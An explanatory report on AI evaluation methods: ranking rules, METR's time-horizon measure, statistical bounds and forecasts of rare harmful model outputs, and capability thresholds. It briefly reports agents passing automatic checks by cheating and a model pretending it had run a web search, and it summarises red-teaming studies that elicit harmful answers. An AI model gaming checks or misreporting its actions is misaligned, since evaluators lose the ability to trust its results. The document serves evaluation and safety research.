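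*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang et al., 2026) shows that the result can change abruptly with the mix of users or prompts. In its example, people vote on pairs of answers from three models. Among English speakers, model 1 beats models 2 and 3, and model 2 beats model 3. Among Spanish speakers, the only difference is that model 3 beats model 1, so the models form a cycle. All the wins are by the same margin. Model 1 gets all the probability if English speakers have slightly more than half of the weight, but models 1 and 3 get about half each if English speakers have slightly less than half.

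Khalaf and colleagues propose *robust lotteries*. Testers state a starting mix and how much of the weight might move between groups, and the rule finds the probabilities of picking each model that give the best worst-case result within that range. The researchers tested this on votes from LMArena, grouped by the language of the prompt. The ordinary rule gave all the probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro. With full protection against changes in the mix of languages, the robust rule divided it among Gemini and three other models. On held-out votes, greater protection raised the win rate in the groups with the worst results and lowered it slightly in those with the best.

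This is useful for a company that can offer several models, but it doesn't produce a ranking. A model is certain to get all the probability if it does at least as well as every other model in every group and beats each of them in at least one. An ordinary average gives a stable leader under nearly the same condition.

### Which changes each rule resists

| Rule | What the result resists | What can still change it |
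|---|---|---|
| Average score | Adding other agents | Copied tasks; a task whose scores spread out or bunch together |
| Nash averaging | Copied tasks or agents | A new hard task; new agents; rescaled scores |
| Deviation ratings | Copied tasks or agents; a task becoming equally harder for all | A new task that separates the agents differently; rescaled scores |
| Voting | Any change that keeps the agents' order on every task | Copied tasks; under some rules, new agents |
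| Robust lotteries | Changes of mix within the stated range (worst-case guarantee only) | Changes outside that range; new groups |

All of these rules start from a table of scores, so they can't give weight to a task that isn't in it. In Nash averaging, for example, the task player can expose an agent's weaknesses only on tasks that testers have already run.

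## METR's time horizon and the tasks behind it

All the ranking rules above start from a table of agents and tasks. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that also tests models for developers before release, adds how long each task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used these times to express an AI model's ability in hours and minutes. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. A horizon of 12 hours depends on which tasks METR uses as well as on the model.

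### How METR chooses and times its tasks

Version 1.1 of METR's suite, released in January 2026, has 228 tasks. These include 66 short software tasks, 157 from a collection called HCAST and five from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems (Barry, 2026, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a METR research note). Most of the suite involves software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The shortest tasks take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that checks whether the result passes, so the suite excludes work that only a person could judge.

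METR describes how it times tasks in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page with its latest measurements. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and asks them to finish each task as quickly as possible, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) put the share of such tasks at 29% in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

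Both the individual times and the estimates are rough. Barry calculates that 80% of individual times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. The people being timed also start without any background knowledge, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer, not by someone who already knows the project.

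An AI agent then attempts each task several times, usually six or eight. METR chooses the harness beforehand by trying the model on a separate, smaller set of tasks. Afterwards, reviewers look for runs that passed the automatic check by cheating, and rescore them.

### From passes and failures to a horizon

For each model, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success on a task from its length, t:

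chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance of success is 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It also divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family of similar tasks, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. This is a compromise between treating near-copies as independent evidence and ignoring them.

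The 80% horizon can also be calculated from h and β, as h × (1/4)^(1/β). Barry's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model in March 2026, imply a 50% horizon (h) of about 12 hours and a slope (β) of about 0.6. With these values, the curve predicts success on 82% of one-hour tasks and 37% of 30-hour tasks, and the 80% horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes.

A model with a 50% horizon of eight hours and a slope of 1 would have an 80% horizon of two hours, so it would rank below Opus 4.6 at 50% and above it at 80%. Kwa (2026), in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, warns that the two horizons are not independent, because a two-parameter curve can't fit high and low success rates separately. Better results on tasks a model usually fails can flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon.

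An agent can average 50% success on tasks of a given length while always succeeding on some and always failing on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of all sets of repeated attempts at a task had the same result every time, whereas about 60% would have if the attempts had been independent. Repeating the same tasks therefore adds little information, and the horizon depends mainly on which tasks of each length are in the suite.

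### Where the task distribution enters

Nguyen and Fithian's definition makes this dependence explicit. Let D be the distribution that the tasks come from. Then, for a given model,

p(t) = the average success rate on tasks from D that take a person time t

q-time horizon = the length t at which p(t) = q

Each average covers tasks of a single length. If testers add more short tasks of the same sort, a model's overall score rises but its true horizon stays the same. The horizon has this advantage over an ordinary average, but it still depends on the mix of tasks at each length.

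Suppose agent A has a horizon of four hours on coding tasks and one hour on security tasks, with a slope of 1 for both. Its overall horizon is about 3.1 hours if 80% of the tasks at every length are coding tasks, and about 1.3 hours if 20% are. Agent B, with the opposite strengths, has horizons of about 1.3 and 3.1 hours on the same two mixes. Changing the mix therefore reverses their ranking, even if the number of tasks at each length stays the same.

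The mix of task types in METR's suite can also vary with task length. Barry notes that the task types that happen to be common at a given length strongly influence the results. METR's staff designed the tasks instead of drawing them from a known population, so D is an idealisation, and nobody can draw another 228 tasks from it to see how the results change.

### Human time and difficulty for AI

METR's curve resembles a simple item-response model in which a task's difficulty is the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian relaxed that assumption by estimating each task's difficulty for AI from the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks, and by letting the relationship between difficulty and human time take a more flexible shape.

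Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. A model therefore needs much less improvement to extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The correction mattered most for older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and moved some of their horizons outside METR's 95% intervals. It barely changed the fitted curves for the strongest models.

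Nguyen and Fithian also found that their estimates of the models' abilities, once rescaled, almost exactly matched METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale (R² of 0.996). METR's plot may therefore measure general ability on these tasks better than literal task length. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty could again rise faster or slower with human time for tasks longer than those in the suite.

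### How far one model's horizon can move

Barry considers the task distribution the largest source of uncertainty in the results, ahead of any statistical choice. METR estimates the uncertainty with a bootstrap that redraws task families, tasks and attempts and refits the curve each time. The resulting 95% intervals often extend a factor of two in either direction, and they don't account for kinds of work missing from the suite.

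Barry also tried other reasonable ways of analysing the same results. The table shows some of their effects on Opus 4.6.

| Change to the data or analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Count every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 hours |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Use private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
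| Use private tasks only, and correct for errors in task lengths | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The correction for errors in task lengths is very uncertain. Barry added extra random error to the lengths, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to zero error.

A few tasks can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. METR has published 34 of its 228 tasks, including all five from RE-Bench. When horizons are calculated from only the private tasks, most models' horizons change by 5–10%, but that of Opus 4.6 falls by 40%. Almost all of its advantage over Opus 4.5 on the public tasks came from RE-Bench. On four of the five RE-Bench tasks, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0–50% of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86–100%.

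Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on the published tasks, and Barry ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.6 also does particularly well on similar optimisation problems. So a handful of tasks that suit a model's real strength can add almost five hours to its time horizon.

In the second row of the table, counting all the short tasks as successes lowers the horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the change can only improve a model's record. Occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which pushes the 50% point further out. Without those failures, the curve can be steeper and reach 50% at a shorter task length. METR's horizon can therefore fall when a model does better on some tasks and no worse on the others, which an average score never does.

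This problem disappears if all models share one slope. Each model's best-fitting horizon then makes the weighted number of predicted successes equal the weighted number of actual successes. The predicted number rises with the horizon, so models that have attempted the same tasks rank in order of their weighted average scores. New tasks can still reorder the models, as they can under any weighted average. Barry found that a shared slope also gave the best predictions on task families left out of the fit, and Nguyen and Fithian use a shared slope as their baseline.

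### From suite 1.0 to suite 1.1

The first suite, from March 2025, had 170 tasks. For version 1.1, METR added longer tasks and, as *METR Time Horizons* notes, removed some flawed ones. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. In announcing the new version, METR (2026) said this lowered the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. However, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

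METR also reported that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are in the suite. With the first suite, the horizon of the leading models doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025. With version 1.1, the doubling time is about 4 months. These figures are not a clean comparison of the two suites, because METR did not re-estimate the horizons of models from before 2023. Progress may also have sped up, as the original report suggested for 2024.

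METR has said that it mostly builds tasks that models can't yet do. This is sensible for a suite that has to distinguish between future models, but it can make progress look faster than it is. As an extreme example, suppose METR writes 20 ten-hour tasks, the best current model solves 8 of them, and METR keeps only the 12 it fails. That model now scores 0% on ten-hour tasks instead of 40%. If its successor solves half of the original 20 and half of the remaining 12, it scores 50% either way, so the selection makes a 10-point improvement look like a 50-point one.

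### How the suite ran out of hard tasks

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less, so METR needed longer ones as models improved. Version 1.1 added some, but by March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, described the suite as nearly saturated. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

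The upper limit is so high because the suite has few tasks that show where the model's success rate falls below half. If a model passes every task, raising the horizon h always improves the fit, so the method gives no finite horizon. A strong model that still fails a few families of tasks gets a finite estimate, but some of METR's random redraws leave out most of those families. The refitted curve then barely declines over the range of task lengths in the data, which gives a very long horizon.

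In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current task suite. That model was still the latest in Nguyen and Fithian's October analysis. METR needed tasks that the best models often fail, so adding more short ones would not have helped much. Longer tasks are expensive to build and even more expensive to time.

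### Horizons in other kinds of work

METR has applied the method to other domains and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A 12-hour horizon on METR's suite therefore gives little idea of the horizon for legal or managerial work, even if both are growing.

The time horizon works less well as a measure in some domains. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study that found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of work tasks. If success barely falls as tasks get longer, a small change in a model's success rate can change its horizon greatly.

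Within software, METR also found that agents did worse on tasks with more of the complications of real work. Their scores dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check. Both findings suggest that the suite's clear instructions and automatic checks make the time horizon longer than it would be on ordinary work.

### The November 2026 update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November 2026, presents new evidence about capabilities that matter for AI research and development. The second half of the title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and tasks that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time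 Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

The growth continued on tasks with checkable answers. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to the same report, which is about a tenfold increase per year. A working week is longer than any task in suite 1.1, so this result depends on the new tasks and on how accurately METR has estimated their lengths.

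Models did much worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. In another test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks resemble parts of AI research for which nobody can write a simple automatic check. Developers can also train models more easily on coding and mathematics, where a program can reward correct answers.

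A single horizon would be quite different if it included such tasks. Suppose a model has a horizon of 40 hours on checkable tasks, with the same slope as Opus 4.6, and fails all judgment tasks. If a fifth of the tasks at every length require judgment, the model needs to succeed on 62.5% of the others to reach 50% overall, so its horizon falls to about 17 hours. If more than half the tasks at every length require judgment, it can't reach 50% at any length and has no 50% horizon.

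### Is the trend more reliable than the level?

Many researchers trust the trend more than any single model's estimated horizon. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, even a tenfold error of this kind would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by about a year.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested in late November how uncertainty in human times affects the final results. An error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Including failed human attempts as well as successful ones would raise horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

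*WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the method to a different set of machine-learning tasks and makes a similar argument. METR allowed the people it timed on RE-Bench to use AI assistance, while the WeirdML baseline assumes a researcher working without it. This difference could shift horizons considerably but should affect doubling times less.

These comparisons are mostly about how long a person takes, and they give only limited evidence about what happens when the tasks change. The trend carries over to another test distribution only if the ratio between horizons on the two distributions stays constant. Suppose horizons on METR's tasks double every 4 months, and the ratio of those horizons to horizons on real work doubles every 12 months. Horizons on real work then double only every 6 months, because 1/4 − 1/12 = 1/6.

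Newer models have longer horizons, so an error in recorded task times that depends on task length also changes the trend. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, which the available data can't rule out. If so, the recorded times for long tasks are too short, and horizons have grown faster than the plot indicates. Barry suspects the opposite error, since the longest recorded times in a noisy set are likely to be overestimates.

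Training could also change the ratio. If developers increasingly train models on tasks like METR's, newer models will improve more on the suite than elsewhere, as shash42 (2025) argues in *How to game the METR plot*. shash42's further claim that the logistic curve almost guarantees a steady exponential trend goes too far. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the fit never uses release dates, and a new model with the same results as its predecessor would get the same horizon. The concern about training still stands, and it also weakens the evidence from other domains. In a reply on Transformer, a news site about AI, a critic of METR's graph argues that the other benchmarks share many of its problems, including estimated human times and intensive training by developers, so similar trends on them don't independently confirm METR's.

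The most direct challenge comes from data on how staff at AI companies use AI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons based on METR's results with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. The METR-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would amount to a delay of about 18 months at the latest doubling time. But Naam reports that the gap is growing, and that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's plot had predicted.

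This is a weaker test than two direct measurements would be. Naam estimated these models' METR horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rather than using METR's own measurements. The companies' figures also come from different tasks and possibly different definitions of success. Still, if the gap really is growing, METR's doubling time doesn't apply to that work.

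The original paper found a shorter doubling time on SWE-bench Verified than on METR's own tasks, and its researchers attributed the difference to that benchmark's estimates of human time. So both the tasks and the way of timing them can affect the slope. Extrapolation is uncertain even if the tasks stay the same. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable trend shapes to the results from suite 1.1. They fit about equally well but produce very different forecasts.

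### Which models could change places

The published changes in intervals and doubling times suggest which models could plausibly have swapped ranks between suites 1.0 and 1.1, or in the November update, though they don't establish that any did. Models released within a few months of each other could easily swap, while those released years apart probably would not. With a doubling time of 4 months, a leading model has about eight times the horizon of the leading model from a year earlier. Dropping the public tasks shortened the horizon of Opus 4.6 by a factor of about 1.7, equivalent to three months of progress. It would still have ranked above Opus 4.5, whose horizon was about five hours.

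All of the models failed the task of designing evaluations, so it doesn't yet distinguish between them, but it could affect their ranking once some begin to succeed.

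## Estimating rare successes from a sample of tasks

When METR asked models to design new evaluations, none of them succeeded. Their true success rate could still be above zero, and even a tiny rate will produce some successes if people use a model often enough. The same statistics apply whether the rare event is an agent solving a very hard task or a model giving a harmful answer that it usually refuses to give.

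### What 60 failures rule out

Suppose testers draw n tasks independently from one generator and the agent fails them all. If its true success rate is r, the chance of this result is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of r at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 60 tasks the bound is 4.9%, and 3/n is a good approximation, giving 5%. Testers who accept less confidence need fewer tasks. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies such bounds to trained agents such as a simulated walking robot. For a 5% bound at 90% confidence, it requires 45 episodes if none fail, 77 if one fails, and 105 if two fail.

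If an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring on each draw, there is a 94% chance (0.999⁶⁰) that it won't occur in a test of this size, which has 60 draws. Over 1,000 draws, the chance of it occurring at least once is 63%. Testers would need about 3,000 tasks without a success to bring the upper bound down to 1 in 1,000.

The bound holds only for the distribution the testers sampled. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports an upper limit of 13.9% after no events in 20 trials, and states that this is no guarantee for classes outside the sample. The tasks also have to be independent. If the 60 tasks are ten groups of six near-copies, and an agent gets the same result on every copy within a group, the testers have only ten independent results and the bound rises to 26%.

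Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test that finds no harmful answers should change our estimate of a model's rate of harmful answers. Suppose that rate is either 1% or 0.5%. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answer, the odds shift by a factor of 14 towards the lower rate. If the two possible rates are instead 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3. A test large enough for common problems can therefore provide almost no evidence about rare ones.

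The formula also assumes that testers chose n in advance. If they check the bound after every task and stop as soon as it looks good enough, each check is another chance to stop on a wrong bound. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) derive a bound on the chance that the next session contains a kind of failure testers haven't seen. This bound stays valid however often testers check it. They tried it on records of about 5,000 coding sessions, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%.

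### Reweighting results to a new distribution

If testers know how a new distribution differs from the one they sampled, they can reweight their results. Let q(x) be the probability of task x under the original generator and p(x) its probability under the new one. Then

weight of task x = p(x) / q(x)

estimated success rate under p = the average of (weight × result), where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0

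*Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) uses weights of this kind to predict a model's score on a new benchmark from its results on an old one.

The cost is that a few heavily weighted tasks can dominate the average. The *effective sample size* measures this loss:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

*Stable Asynchrony* (2026) describes the effective sample size, which it credits to the statistician Kong, as the number of samples that effectively contribute to the estimate. Suppose a generator makes 90% coding tasks and 10% security tasks, and testers want the success rate for an equal mix. Out of 60 tasks, the 54 coding tasks each get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and the six security tasks each get a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weights add up to 60 and their squares to about 167, so the effective sample size is 60²/167, or about 22.

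Testers can limit this loss by raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1, an approach that *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) discusses. Taking the square root of each weight in the example raises the effective sample size to 48. However, security tasks then have 25% of the total weight instead of the intended 50%, so the estimate is for the wrong mix of tasks.

If the agent failed all 60 tasks, the reweighted estimate is zero whatever the weights are. The uncertainty now comes mainly from the six security tasks. Six failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 39%, so the agent could succeed on almost 20% of tasks in the equal mix, which is four times the original bound.

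Reweighting can't cover tasks that the original generator never produces, because q(x) is zero for them and the weight is undefined. If such tasks make up 10% of the new distribution, the agent might succeed on all of them, and no number of tasks from the old generator can bring the upper bound below 10%. Li, Hays and colleagues extend their method to new distributions, but only if testers know the ratio p(x)/q(x) and it never exceeds some fixed number. Testers can keep the ratio bounded by drawing some of their tasks from the new distribution, but they can't sample tasks from uses that don't exist yet.

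### Forecasting the worst of many queries

A pass/fail result discards information about how close a model came to the event. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this information to forecast what will happen over far more queries than they test. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw a small set of queries, such as 1,000, from the distribution of interest.
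2. For each query, estimate p, the probability that the model's answer shows the behaviour. Testers can sample many answers, or calculate the probability of one particular answer directly.
3. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which is higher when p is higher.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the fraction of queries that exceed it.
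5. Extend the line to the rarer fraction that matters, such as 1 in 100,000, and convert the score there back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, once a score is high enough, the logarithm of the fraction of values above it decreases roughly linearly as the score rises.

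For example, suppose that 1 query in 100 has a p above 10⁻⁴ and 1 in 1,000 has a p above 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If the straight line continues, the exponent shrinks by another quarter with every tenfold increase in queries, to 2.25 and then 1.69. The forecast p is therefore about 0.6% for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 2% for the worst of 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for harmful information about 19 substances, with up to 100,000 generated queries for each. The table gives the average error, in orders of magnitude, in forecasting the highest p among the later queries. An error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

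| Queries tested | Worst of 10,000 | Worst of 50,000 | Worst of 90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.15 | 2.20 | 1.33 |
| 200 | 1.80 | 1.82 | 1.16 |
| 500 | 1.41 | 1.71 | 1.43 |
| 1,000 | 1.29 | 1.37 | 1.21 |

Testing more queries usually reduced the error. The figures for 50,000 and 90,000 queries are noisier because 100,000 queries are enough for only one trial of either size per substance and model. Across all settings, the average error was 1.7, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

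The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7, so the other forecasts must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Forecasts of how many queries would exceed a given p were more accurate, and their average error fell from 0.84 with 100 queries to 0.76 with 1,000.

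These experiments cover at most about three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, and the later queries always came from the same generator. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but they haven't tested it at that scale.

### Measuring rare answers with fewer samples

Step 2 takes many samples when p is small. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. It alters a model's internal activity so that the model gives harmful answers more often, samples answers from the altered model, and weights each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This is the same reweighting formula, applied to answers instead of tasks. The method can estimate a probability of about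 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. It requires access to the model's weights, and the altered model must be able to produce every answer that the original can.

The study also shows that testing only one answer per request can miss many of the requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. Llama gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after about 1,000 samples per request.

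Small changes in wording had large effects. The researchers had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. In one case, Qwen's probability of a harmful answer went from 0.02% to 45%, so an accurate estimate for one wording can be far off for another. Estimates from 30% of the rewordings predicted the worst cases among the other 70% fairly well. But the rewordings were split at random, so most requests probably had versions in both groups, which makes this an easier test than forecasting for new requests.

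Other methods keep the original model and concentrate sampling on promising cases. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) does this with partly written answers, and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) does it with prompts. The second paper covers behaviour that looks harmless but is costly, such as answers that run to 20,000 tokens (pieces of words). Its method starts with 1,000 random prompts, keeps the 100 with the longest answers, and generates variations whose answers are at least as long as the shortest of those. Each round of selection multiplies the probability by 0.1. For one Nemotron model, 93% of the prompts reached the limit after two rounds, so the estimate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.93, or 0.93%. This took 2,800 prompts, and plain sampling would need many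 more for rarer events.

That figure depends on the generator of random prompts, which Eshra and colleagues build from a language model's vocabulary. When they used the Nemotron model's own vocabulary instead of a small Qwen model's, the estimate rose from 0.93% to 54.5%. Across their tests, changing the generator shifted estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. They conclude that such a probability is a property of a model and a prompt distribution together, and they don't treat their figures as estimates for real use.

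### Agents whose worst failures are easier to forecast

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines when the forecasts of Jones and colleagues go wrong. If the highest scores follow a straight line, the usual way of fitting it tends to overestimate the risk slightly. The forecast can be far too low if later queries include a rare, risky kind that the test set lacks. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecasts underestimated the highest probability of an offensive reply for all eleven models tested.

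One game, in which a language model must keep a password secret, includes this problem by design. About 0.3% of the prompts are attacks optimised against the model. A test set of 44 prompts contains none of these attacks about 87% of the time, while a later set of 891 contains at least one about 94% of the time. A forecasting method has no information about a kind of prompt that is missing from its data unless the common prompts carry some.

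Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model instead of the method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small test set and a large "deployment" set, use the test set to forecast the worst scores in the deployment set, and train the model to reduce the forecast error. On new passwords, the squared error fell by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 when they trained the model only to leak less. They also tried this on an agent that crosses a grid while avoiding traps. About 0.15% of the grid layouts contain many traps. The error fell by a factor of 14, about the same as with ordinary training for higher reward (15), and the agent's worst result also improved.

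This kind of training could also make forecasts accurate by making the model worse. In a version without safeguards, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method prevents this by blocking changes that would directly raise a task's risk. The approach requires scores for a large set of realistic tasks during training, so it is most useful to developers who expect to make many forecasts later from small test sets.

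### Whether later queries resemble earlier ones

All of these estimates assume either that later queries come from the same distribution as the sample or that testers know how the distribution has changed. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this assumption with OpenAI's data in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations between users and earlier models, had a new model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, they compared these forecasts with its actual behaviour.

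For GPT-5.4, the researchers could separate the effect of changes in conversations over time from other errors by having the model reply to conversations from both before and after its release. With a perfect simulated environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. The largest actual error was 21-fold, for using a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the true rate was 35.2. Most of this gap came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

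So the mix of conversations changed little enough between these releases for forecasts of average rates to be useful. Across three models, forecasts from older public conversations, collected in 2023 and 2024, were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent conversations. All these forecasts were for ordinary ChatGPT conversations and left out business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files, where use may change faster. The study simulated coding agents separately, but only on work by OpenAI's own staff.

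Forecasts of the worst case are much more sensitive to such changes than averages are. If a new kind of query replaces 1 in every 1,000, the average rate of misbehaviour can rise by at most 0.1 percentage points. But 10,000 later queries will include about ten of the new kind, and any of them could be the worst. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still have very different extremes, given enough queries. In their password game, the squared error of the forecast rose from 3.08 to 13.83 when the test set contained only the mildest type of attack.

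Williams and colleagues acknowledge both limits. A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. If a new model can use tools that earlier models lacked, old conversations may never prompt it to misuse those tools.

### Random use and deliberate search

Some users look for a query that works. Suppose that 1 query in 1,000 always succeeds and the rest never do. Someone who picks queries at random succeeds 0.1% of the time, but someone who has found the query that works succeeds every time and can share it with others. Even if a query works only once in 10,000 attempts on average, about 63% of the people who try it 10,000 times will succeed at least once.

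A bound from random draws is still useful if the mix of tasks changes only moderately in use. If no task becomes more than five times as common, the success rate can rise at most fivefold, so 60 failures in 60 draws still give an upper bound of about 24%. CVaR limits the effect of a new generator in the same way. A deliberate search has no such limit because it can select a single task every time. If the agent can do that task, its success rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 100%, even though 60 random draws would probably have missed the task.

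Testers can also search for failures automatically, but Eshra and colleagues point out that this shows where and how a model fails, not how often. Jones and colleagues add that a search may find cases too rare to matter in practice, and that a search in the wrong place may miss real ones. Their forecasts can still help testers plan a search. When they used the forecasts to choose which of two models should write queries on a fixed budget, they picked the better one 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the two differed by more than a factor of 100.

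The strength of the evidence from a failed search depends on how often the search would have succeeded if the model had the ability. In Kaur's example, a search succeeds 90% of the time against a risky model and 10% of the time against a safe one, so one failure shifts the odds towards "safe" by a factor of nine. About 4,400 clean random prompts would shift the odds by the same amount if the two possible rates were 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. If the search succeeds 90% of the time against both models, its failure gives no evidence either way. Kaur's rates are illustrative, and testers rarely know the real ones. They could estimate them by running the same search on models whose abilities they already know, although a method that works on those models may still miss what a new one can do.

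## What sampled tasks can show about dangerous capabilities

Developers use dangerous capability evaluations to decide whether to release a model, who may use it, and which safeguards it needs. Regulators rely on capability tests too. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) point out that the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks in several of its main provisions. These decisions usually depend on whether a model has a capability above some threshold rather than on which model ranks first. Testers therefore have to judge whether low scores on a sample of tasks mean the model lacks the capability.

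### Capability thresholds

The table lists some of the thresholds in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, with the company's verdicts as of 1 September 2026.

| Threshold | What a model must be able to do to cross it | Verdict on Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1 (known chemical or biological weapons) | Significantly help people with basic technical training | Uncertain, but Anthropic assumes it has crossed |
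| CB-2 (novel weapons) | Stand in for the scarce experts such a project would otherwise need | Not crossed |
| Automated AI research | Replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress | Not crossed |
| Cyber Tier 2 | Run entire cyber operations autonomously and develop novel attacks | Not crossed, but getting closer |

None of these thresholds is defined by comparison with another model. Mythos 5.1 could be better at biology than every earlier model and still be unable to substitute for a specialist. It could also be able to substitute for one while being worse at biology than some earlier models.

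Rankings matter when developers use them as a shortcut for choosing safeguards. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged that the model posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5, and chose its safeguards partly on that basis. This reasoning fails if a different set of tasks would rank Opus 5 above Mythos 5.

### A correct ranking with a wrong verdict

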